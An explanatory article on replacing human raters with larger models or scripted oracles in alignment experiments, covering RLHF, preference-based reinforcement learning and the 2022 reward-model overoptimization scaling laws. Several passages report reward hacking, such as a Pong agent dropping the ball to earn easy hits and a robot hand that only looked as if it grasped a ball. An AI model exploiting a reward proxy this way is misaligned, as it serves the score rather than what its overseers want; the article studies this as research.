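# Using a larger model in place of human raters in alignment experiments

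## Where human judgment enters an alignment experiment and how a model can replace it

Much of the experimental work in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, depends on human judgment. Someone may have to read two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one, or play a game with a trained agent to find out whether it cooperates. An experiment may need thousands of these judgments to produce a meaningful result. People are slow and cost money, so researchers often use a stand-in, which is a model or program that gives the judgments or takes the actions that a person otherwise would. The stand-in is often a larger model than the one under study, and it can let a researcher finish in hours an experiment that would take weeks with people. Whether the result also holds for people depends a good deal on whose role the stand-in took and at what point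 in the experiment.

### From two outputs to a trained policy

Human judgment is easiest to see in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF to teach language models to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers started with a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. For each post, a hired labeler picked the better of two candidate summaries. This choice is a preference label, which records which of two outputs a rater prefers, without a grade or a reason. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

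Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new summary the model writes, which is more than labelers could provide. The team therefore trained a reward model, a second language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, to give scores that matched the labelers' choices. During reinforcement learning, which involves no humans, the model in training (called the policy) writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named PPO adjusts the policy towards outputs that score higher.

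Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took the same steps with requests that OpenAI's customers typed into its models. They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Labelers preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how training recipes have since added many more rounds and stages. But any stage that uses preferences still needs a person or a model to supply the labels.

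The step from choices to scores uses a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. Every output gets a score r, and the model assumes that a rater comparing outputs A and B picks A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the probability that the labeler chooses A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73 because, as Lambert points out, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. During training, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

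Under this formula, two labelers who each pick A with probability 0.73 will make the same choice only about 61% of the time. The labelers Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement is label noise, meaning random errors and inconsistency, and some comes from people wanting different things.

A policy that chases a reward model's score drifts away from the model it started as, and researchers need a number for how far it has gone. They use KL divergence. Take outputs that the trained policy writes, work out for each one how much more probable it is under the trained policy than under the starting model, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average:

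KL = average of [log P_trained(output) − log P_start(output)]

The log ratio is zero if training changed nothing. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and one nat means the policy's outputs are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log ratio from the reward to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep it near the sort of text the reward model saw in training, where that model's scores are more trustworthy. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still include such a penalty as of 2026.

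A researcher can also push towards a high score without training the policy. In best-of-n, the researcher draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the top one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used best-of-n alongside reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Conveniently, its KL divergence from the original policy follows directly from n, as log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 16 moves the output distribution by 1.8 nats, and the best of 1,000 by 5.9.

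### What the people cost

Labelers spent thousands of hours labeling the Reddit summaries. Newer tasks can be even slower. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), an annotator needed about seven minutes (419 seconds) for one plain comparison of two long answers to a deliberately difficult question.

Measuring how often raters prefer a new policy to an old one, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 2,500 comparisons. At seven minutes each, that is about 290 hours for a single point on a graph, and a curve with 20 points takes 5,800 hours. Gao and colleagues said they left human labelers out of their 2022 study because the effects were small and the curves needed many measurements.

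Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at $1 to more than $10 as of 2026, and one from a frontier model at less than a cent. At those prices, the 2,500 comparisons would cost at least $2,500 from people and under $25 from a model. Lambert writes that a typical vendor contract for human data runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and that the buyer should expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches.

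The price gap depends heavily on the model and the task, though, and can nearly vanish for labels simpler than preferences. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a crowdworker cost of about £0.41 per example, with three people labeling each, against an estimated $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro and a quarter of a cent for a model run on one's own hardware. For hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of 8.3 cents per human label and a tenth of a cent per GPT-5.2 label. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) objects that the price of a call may not reflect the actual cost of the computation. The speed advantage is harder to dispute, because models work around the clock and a researcher can run many copies at once.

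### What a stand-in can be asked to do

A model can label training data in place of human raters. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes labels from models and from simple rules, such as assuming that a larger language model's answer is better than a smaller one's. In some experiments the labeler is a gold model, a fixed and usually large model whose judgments the researchers treat as the truth. A smaller model, called the proxy reward model, learns from those labels, and the policy trains against it. In other experiments the labeler is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. An LLM judge set up to imitate human raters, including their noise and disagreement, is called a simulated annotator. Labeling mistakes are dangerous because they end up in the score the policy is trained on, so the policy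 can learn to produce the outputs that the labeler misjudges.

A model can also replace human raters in evaluating the results after training. According to Lambert, LLM judges are used far more for evaluation than for labeling. An evaluation error doesn't change the trained policy, but it can make the wrong method rank first. If the same judge also supplied the training labels, it will score any of its quirks that the policy learned as successes.

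A model can also replace a human participant in the experiment. A simulated partner plays the human's side in a cooperative game, and a simulated user plays the customer in a test of an AI agent. Each move or message from the model changes the situation the agent faces next, so a small early departure from human behavior can lead to a conversation no real customer would have.

Replacing human raters in an experiment is different from using AI feedback to build a product, although the machinery looks much the same. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model compares two answers using a written principle, and its choices become training data. The company wants a good assistant, so it benefits if the model's labels are better than a tired contractor's. A researcher testing whether doubling the number of labels makes RLHF more robust may discard the trained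 policy afterwards, but needs the finding to hold when people give the labels. A model that doesn't make the mistakes tired people make could therefore be a worse substitute for human raters in the experiment.

In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues argue that synthetic feedback should be central to testing RLHF methods, because it permits many cheap experiments and fair comparisons. They also think it is insufficient, because it leaves out fatigue, distraction, delay, misunderstanding and disagreement between labelers. A method designed to cope with inconsistent raters may therefore look pointless in an experiment where the rater is perfectly consistent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages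 out noise but doesn't remove a bias that every label shares. The rule is rough, since Lambert also warns, in a chapter on collecting preferences, of subtle biases in human data, including a preference for long answers and flattery.

### Four standards for a good output

A "good" output can mean four different things in these experiments. If the output is a summary of a medical leaflet, the goal is for the reader to come away correctly informed. A human rater with a few minutes to spare picks the summary that seems likely to do that. A gold model trained on such raters' choices gives a higher score to the summary that resembles the ones they picked. A proxy reward model trained on the gold model's ratings scores summaries by how closely they resemble the ones the gold model rated highly. Each standard after the first imitates the one before it and can differ from it.

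What raters prefer can differ greatly from what is really wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labelers had to guess what customers meant by their prompts, and that they were paid to make choices under OpenAI's instructions. The paper therefore claims alignment only to a particular group's preferences, not to "human values". In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the two groups agreed on 46% of summarization judgments, though the researchers agreed among themselves on only 60% of a small set of tasks. With detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room, Stiennon and colleagues got labelers to agree with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. This is an improvement, but researchers can also be wrong about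 what a reader needs.

Stiennon and colleagues used human labelers to measure the next gap, between raters and the reward model trained on their judgments. They trained a series of policies against a single reward model, loosening the KL penalty each time, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization helped, but with more of it labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is overoptimization, which means pushing a policy so far towards a proxy's score that quality by the true standard falls. The team's main reward models had a related weakness, a bias towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested on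 these edits preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

If a gold model replaces the human labelers, the same kind of experiment can measure the gap between gold and proxy cheaply and as often as one likes. Gao and colleagues used a reward model from the project of Ouyang and colleagues as their gold model, although it had served as the proxy for human raters in that project. This is reasonable for studying how a proxy diverges from whatever it learned from. But such an experiment can't show the gap between a rater's choice and what was really wanted, however much data it produces, because nobody compares the two. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those people's labels would presumably have given this behavior a high score too.

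| Source of the labels | Check on the result | Gap this measures | Gap this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Human raters | Raters and proxy | What is wanted and raters |
| Gold model | The same gold model | Gold and proxy | What is wanted and raters; raters and gold |
| Gold model or LLM judge | Human raters, on the same outputs | Raters and stand-in | What is wanted and raters |
| Human raters | A known right answer | What is wanted and raters, on that task | The same gap on tasks where nobody knows the answer |

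The work people want chatbots to do rarely has known right answers, but games have a score built into the program. A researcher can treat that score as the goal and replace the human rater with a few lines of code that select whichever stretch of play earned more points. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a common way to test RLHF methods, but they note that the practical tasks that need human feedback generally have no such score.

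## Scripted reward oracles in reinforcement learning

An oracle, or scripted teacher, is a program that picks the higher-scoring of two clips. It works for simulated robots as well as games, as long as the researcher knows the task's true reward. The agent never sees the reward and has to work out the goal from the oracle's choices, a setting called preference-based reinforcement learning.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran the same algorithm with labels from an oracle and from people. Contractors took three to five seconds to choose between two clips, each one to two seconds long. On eight simulated robot tasks, the team compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels. Depending on the task, a human label was worth between half an oracle label and a whole one. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave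 results similar to or slightly worse than the same number from the oracle, and often about as good as 3,300 oracle labels.

Results in a few tasks differed from the average. In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid of tiles, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, human labels trained a better agent than the oracle's did. An agent that drives at random hardly ever passes another car, so the score gave the oracle little basis for choosing between clips, while the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing. Human labels also worked better for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

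Each human result came from a single run, though, while the oracle results were averages of three to five runs, so the Qbert failure could partly be bad luck. An author also did the labeling for two of the robot tasks.

The experiments testing which parts of the algorithm mattered used only oracle labels. The obvious reason is the time human labeling takes. By the paper's own estimate, 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, which is manageable for one run, but testing one change to the algorithm three times on each of seven games would have taken about 115 hours. In one of these tests, the team collected all the labels at the start of training. The agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, which led to endless rallies. The paper concludes that human feedback has to continue throughout training, although no human gave any feedback in that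 test. The conclusion is probably still right, because the agent reaches situations that the early labels didn't cover, whoever gives the labels.

### Raters who try to teach

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues extended the method to nine games and added recordings of an expert player. Most of their experiments used an oracle, with up to 6,800 labels per run. They repeated some with labels from contractors who had no experience of reinforcement learning. Human labels gave similar results to the oracle's in most games, better results only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

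Much of the trouble came from reward shaping, or rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors favored clips in which the agent hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The reward model learned to give hits a high reward, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalize death. The agent became passive as a result.

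Human raters may choose labels to teach the agent, but a scripted oracle labels only by the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues used that difference to trace failures. If an agent does badly with oracle labels, either the reward model has failed to fit the labels or the agent has failed to maximize the learned reward. With human labels, the cause could also be labeling mistakes or a goal that differs from the game's score. The contractors got 5–10% of labels wrong. When the team added errors to the oracle's labels at similar rates, performance fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge but hardly changed in most games. Mistakes therefore explain part of the failure in Montezuma's Revenge, while the different goal is the more likely cause in Pong and Breakout.

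The game's score may be an unfair standard for contractors who were teaching the agent something else. This objection is more plausible for Montezuma's Revenge, where they could sensibly have wanted the agent to stay alive, than for Pong, where they presumably didn't want it to miss the ball on purpose.

### Simulating a flawed rater

By 2021 the perfect oracle was the usual way to test new methods. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) thought it unrealistic but real people too slow for a shared benchmark. Using real people would also leave no exact score for the trained agent, because nobody has access to a person's true reward function. *B-Pref* kept the oracle and gave it human-like faults, one at a time.

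In the rules below, R is the total true reward in a clip, r_t is the reward at step t, and H is the number of steps in the clip.

| Simulated fault | Rule for comparing clips A and B | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Pick A with probability exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)) | β = 1 |
| Mistakes | Pick the clip with the larger R, then flip the answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Short-sightedness | Pick the clip with the larger sum of γ^(H−t) × r_t | γ = 0.9 |
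| Skipped queries | Give no answer if both R_A and R_B are below a threshold | A tenth of the agent's current average reward for a clip of that length |
| Ties | Declare a tie if R_A and R_B differ by less than a threshold | The same threshold |

The noise rule is the Bradley-Terry model with an added constant β, which sets how rational the rater is. At β = 0 the answers are coin flips, and as β grows the rater approaches the perfect oracle. At β = 1, the rater picks the worse clip less than 1% of the time if the clips' total rewards differ by 5. The mistake rule is cruder and gets one answer in ten wrong, even if one robot is walking and the other is lying on its back. Under the short-sightedness rule, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the weight.

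Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before the first query, and recalculates the rewards of past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both usually did well with ties and skipped queries, but often did badly with noise or mistakes. For a four-legged walker, ties and skipped queries gave better results than perfect answers. Christiano and colleagues had built their reward model to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. A similar correction barely helped PEBBLE when the oracle answered wrongly 10% of the time.

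B-Pref's settings are round numbers that aren't fitted to data from people, though an error rate of 10% is at least close to what Ibarz and colleagues saw. None of the faults it simulates resembles that of the contractor who rewards hitting the ball. Besides being noisier than an oracle, people give less informative kinds of answer and can label less of the data, as Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) point out in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*.

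Simulated errors may also be distributed unrealistically. People rarely err at a constant rate, since similar clips are harder to tell apart. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made a scripted teacher err more on particular kinds of pair. They tested *RIME* (2024), a method that filters out suspicious labels and had done well when errors fell at random. On a running task with 30% of labels wrong, RIME reached a return of 473 with random errors, but only 182 when the errors fell on the pairs its reward model was least able to separate. Across the types and rates of error on that task, RIME was not the best method in 94% of cases, although the other methods had no filter.

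A stand-in's error rate alone is also a poor guide to how it will affect training, because some errors do less harm than others. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to label a task in which a cart balances a pole. The model got 46% of labels wrong, hardly better than guessing, but the agent still learned. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely. Most of the model's errors were on images that looked nearly the same, where a wrong answer does little harm.

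### Fifty people per pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple made the most thorough comparison of an oracle with real raters in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each task they trained one policy on human labels, one on oracle labels and one directly on the true reward, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

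Feedback came in ten rounds, from step 10,000 to step 190,000 of a 500,000-step run. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could pick either clip, declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and 100 labeled pairs per round went into training. In total, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgments.

The results below are fractions of the return that the policy trained on the true reward achieved, averaged over each period.

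| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to step 190,000 | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Over the ten rounds of feedback, the two sources were nearly equal, with people ahead only at the start. In a separate test after the first round, when both sources had labeled the same clips, human labels led 0.66 to 0.54 for standing, 0.87 to 0.69 for walking and 1.01 to 0.96 for running. At that stage the walker mostly flails, and many pairs are equally bad. People often called these ties, while the oracle always picked a winner based on a tiny difference in reward. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties explain the human advantage. This fits B-Pref's result for the four-legged walker and suggests that an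 oracle that can declare ties is a better stand-in for human raters.

After the last round, policies trained on the oracle's labels began to outperform those trained on human labels, most of all for standing. According to Metcalf and colleagues, this is because once the walker nearly does the task, both clips look about right and a person can no longer tell which is better, while the oracle still has the exact reward. The policy trained to walk from human labels learned to run instead, with both feet leaving the ground. For walking and running, ties also became more common again after step 110,000.

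This explanation fits walking better than standing. If people couldn't tell the clips apart, they should have disagreed more or declared more ties. Instead, their agreement rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For standing, the task with the largest gap, people increasingly preferred one clip to the other. They may have agreed on an idea of good standing that differs from the one in the benchmark's reward function. That function supplied the oracle's labels and also scored every policy, so any such difference puts the human labels at a disadvantage.

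The gap opened after feedback had stopped, with 310,000 steps of training still to go, so the lack of new labels may also have contributed. Metcalf and colleagues say that the reward models trained on human labels generalized less well to the nearly correct behavior that came later. Ibarz and colleagues had found lasting exploitation of a reward model only when they froze it. A few more rounds of human labels might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

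Simple measures of label quality didn't predict the outcome. In the first round, people and the oracle gave the same answer on 75% of pairs for walking and 58% for running, yet running had the smaller difference in results. Training only on the pairs people agreed on most did worse than training on random pairs, with scores of 0.55 against 0.66 for standing and 0.56 against 0.87 for walking.

### Whether oracles are good enough for developing methods

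Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using oracles to develop and ablate methods (removing one component at a time to see what it contributes). In their closing discussion, they are more cautious and limit this use to the period before the last round of feedback.

The evidence doesn't quite show that a method that beats a rival with oracle labels will also beat it with human labels, which is what someone developing a method needs to know. Metcalf and colleagues trained only one preference-learning method, so they couldn't check whether methods would rank the same under both kinds of labels. Oracle labels inflated that method's results by 0.35 for standing and 0.07 for running in the later period. If the error varies this much between tasks, it could also vary between methods.

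Two other papers compared several methods under both human and scripted labels. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) proposed a reward model that considers earlier events in a clip and gives some moments more weight than others. The model did well with both kinds of label. Two older kinds of reward model did worse with human labels than with scripted ones on some easy tasks, including locomotion, so a test with scripted labels alone would have understated the new model's advantage there. The script and the human raters often disagreed. In a maze, for example, a person could see that a robot was heading the right way, while the script only added up the reward at each step. The human raters were the paper's authors, who knew the tasks well, and contractors might have differed from the script in other ways.

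An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found the opposite distortion. They compared their own method with two versions of Preference Transformer that trained the policy with different algorithms. With human labels, the two versions averaged 68 and 62 on locomotion tasks. With scripted labels, the better version scored about the same but the weaker one dropped sharply, so the difference between the two algorithms was much larger than with human labels. An and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

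In both papers, the same method performed best regardless of where the labels came from, and only the margins changed. This is mildly reassuring, though in each case that method was the one the paper proposed. An oracle seems good enough for finding bugs, tracing a failure to its cause and detecting large effects, like the endless rallies in Pong. It is a poor basis for choosing between methods with similar results, as many ablations do. It is least reliable for testing methods meant to handle human error, since the results of Li and colleagues show that which method performs best can depend on which errors the researcher simulates.

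### Scripted teachers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test agents the way they tested the Atari agents of 2017 and 2018. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (February 2026), Dong, He and colleagues described generating preferences from a hidden reward function as standard in preference-based reinforcement learning, and did so for their own evaluations. Li and colleagues also started from a perfect scripted teacher, then corrupted its answers. They report that TREND, a noise-resistant method from 2025, had performed well against labels flipped at a fixed rate. *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) still describes reward learning as typically assuming a teacher who is optimal, or optimal apart from noise.

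One alternative to a scripted oracle is *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which offers reusable datasets of crowdworker labels. These suit methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded behavior, but they can't provide labels for new clips that an agent produces during training. *PrefCLM* (2024) replaces the scripted oracle with several language models that jointly judge a robot's behavior, and Dong and colleagues ran a small pilot with language models as raters. These models don't need a reward function, so they can work on tasks where nobody can write one. But they make their own errors, and a researcher still has to find out whether people make the same ones. Li and colleagues simulated non-expert errors but left user studies of how often non-experts make them to future work.

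## The 2022 study that used a large reward model as the truth

A scripted oracle needs a reward function, and nobody has managed to write one that measures how good an answer to an open-ended request is. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a trained reward model as the oracle instead. They wanted to measure overoptimization precisely enough to predict how far they could optimize a policy against a proxy's score before quality fell, and how much further they could go with a larger proxy or more data.

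### How the experiment worked

The gold model was Ouyang and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter reward model. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained to imitate human-written answers. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring one was labeled as preferred. The team made 100,000 preference labels this way and set a tenth aside for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model along the way. They used these last scores only to measure quality, not to train the policy or the proxy.

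The labels contained no noise, so an answer the gold model scored at 1.01 was always preferred to one it scored at 1.00. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater with those scores would pick the first answer barely more than half the time. Gao and colleagues had tried drawing labels at random instead, but the results were noisier. They also shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

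### Why human labels would not have been precise enough

The training labels alone would have outnumbered Stiennon and colleagues' whole dataset. Measuring the results would have required many more labels. Suppose one policy wins 60% of its comparisons against a fixed opponent and another wins 61%. Raters would have to judge each policy about 19,000 times to separate the two win rates by two standard errors.

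A curve's shape is even harder to measure than its height. The simplest way to estimate how sharply a curve bends is to add the values at two points and subtract twice the value halfway between them. This estimate has six times the variance of a single point's value, so reaching the same precision takes six times as many comparisons at every point.

Existing human data fell far short of this. The labels that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their final reward models include 981 comparisons between a human-written summary and one from a policy at a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, but only 215 for policies at 9.4 nats and 208 at 19.0 nats. With about 200 comparisons, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to determine which of two formulas describes it better.

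A gold model gives an answer the same numerical score every time. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) explains how a researcher can also reuse each score in best-of-n. Suppose the policy has written 60,000 answers to a prompt and both models have scored them all. To find the expected gold score at n = 100, the researcher ranks the answers by proxy score and weights each one's gold score by the chance that it would have the highest proxy score in a random subset of 100. The same scores also give the result for every smaller n. A person reading one answer a minute would need 1,000 hours to score the answers to that one prompt.

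### The two laws

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. The square root follows an observation by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), that reward rose roughly linearly with √KL during training. Their explanation is that a small change of size ε in the policy changes the reward in proportion to ε but the KL divergence in proportion to ε², because KL is at its minimum when the policy hasn't changed. The reward is then proportional to √KL as long as the change stays small.

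If R is the average gold score, the laws are

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The logarithm is natural, and the researchers fit the positive numbers a and b to the data separately for each method. In both laws, a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = ad − bd², so the slope is a − 2bd and the peak lies at

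d* = a / 2b

The maximum gold score is a²/4b. A caption in the paper gives it as a/2b, but that is the distance d at which the score peaks. The score returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice that distance and therefore four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

At the peak, d*, the gold score is b × d*. It returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times d*, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The decline is slower than for best-of-n because log d grows more slowly than d.

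This example illustrates the formulas with made-up coefficients: a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The gold score for best-of-n peaks at 0.80, when d = 2, or 4 nats. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at 0.90, when d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or about 20 nats.

| KL (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
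|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 50 | Out of reach | – | 0.77 |

The position of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a small error in fitting b could produce a large error in the predicted stopping point. If b were 0.17 instead of 0.20, the peak would move from 20 nats to 49.

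The reinforcement learning law also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but the new formula predicted distant points substantially worse. They chose both laws by trying formulas on their data, without deriving them from a theory.

### A prediction beyond the data

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n law using values of n up to 1,000. A formula chosen to fit a set of curves will naturally fit those curves, so they then tested the law by collecting new data with n up to 60,000. It predicted the new part of the curve well.

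The KL formula shows how far this test reached. Line up the policy's possible answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, while the best of n draws has the density n × u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n. This gives

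KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 1,000 the KL divergence is 5.9 nats, and at n = 60,000 it is 10.0. The team drew 60 times as many samples but extended d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The extrapolation is still a real test because the curve bends a lot over this range. With the made-up coefficients above, the gold score would fall from 0.76 to 0.53. The reinforcement learning law also extrapolated from low KL to high KL, but the researchers had already seen the later data when they chose the law.

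The KL formula assumes that each individual answer has a negligible probability, as OpenAI states in its post. If a policy always wrote the same answer, picking the best of 1,000 copies would change nothing, and the true KL divergence would be zero. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives an upper bound that accounts for the probabilities of individual answers. The correction should matter little for paragraph-long answers and more for one-word replies.

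### What moved the curve

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With 90,000 training labels and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, both best-of-*n* coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every proxy, and only *b* fell as the proxy grew. A researcher could therefore estimate the peak for a large proxy from experiments on small ones. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than chance and didn't fit the trend, so the team left them out.

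More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A proxy that gives each answer a 50% chance has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684 with no change in the gold score. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies improved faster after the threshold but didn't reach it substantially earlier. That contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so Gao and colleagues warn that it may be an artifact of their setup. Their labels were also noiseless, so a proxy learning from people would presumably need more than 2,000 comparisons. The coefficients varied less cleanly with data than with proxy size, and the 2022 laws have no explicit term for the number of comparisons. *Revisiting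 scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds one.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, each optimized against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy did not appear to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner, though one might expect it to. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the result would be reassuring only if it also held for much more capable policies.

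Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold score and to make the answers worse after it. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes add to the KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimized. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

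Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at any given KL divergence but left its gold score unchanged. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. Stopping an unpenalized run early would have given the same gold score, so the team set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

This is also the result they trust least, because it seemed sensitive to the training settings. When Gao and colleagues presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter noted that training with a penalty and stopping early must produce different policies, since their proxy scores differed even though their gold scores didn't. Gao guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to cover the same distance and that "those extra steps do something weird". He had seen the same result in other environments, but not with some other settings.

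### Two explanations for the fall

Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues used two of them to interpret their coefficients.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the proxy's errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better players than average, but they won't be as exceptional at basketball as they are in height.

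Let X be an answer's gold score and Z an independent error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. If both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, then

expected gold score = proxy score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose Var(X) is 1 and Var(Z) is 0.25, so the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of 1.6, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 3.2. The shortfall doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, but under these assumptions the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. The gold scores in the experiment eventually fell, so the fall must have had another cause.

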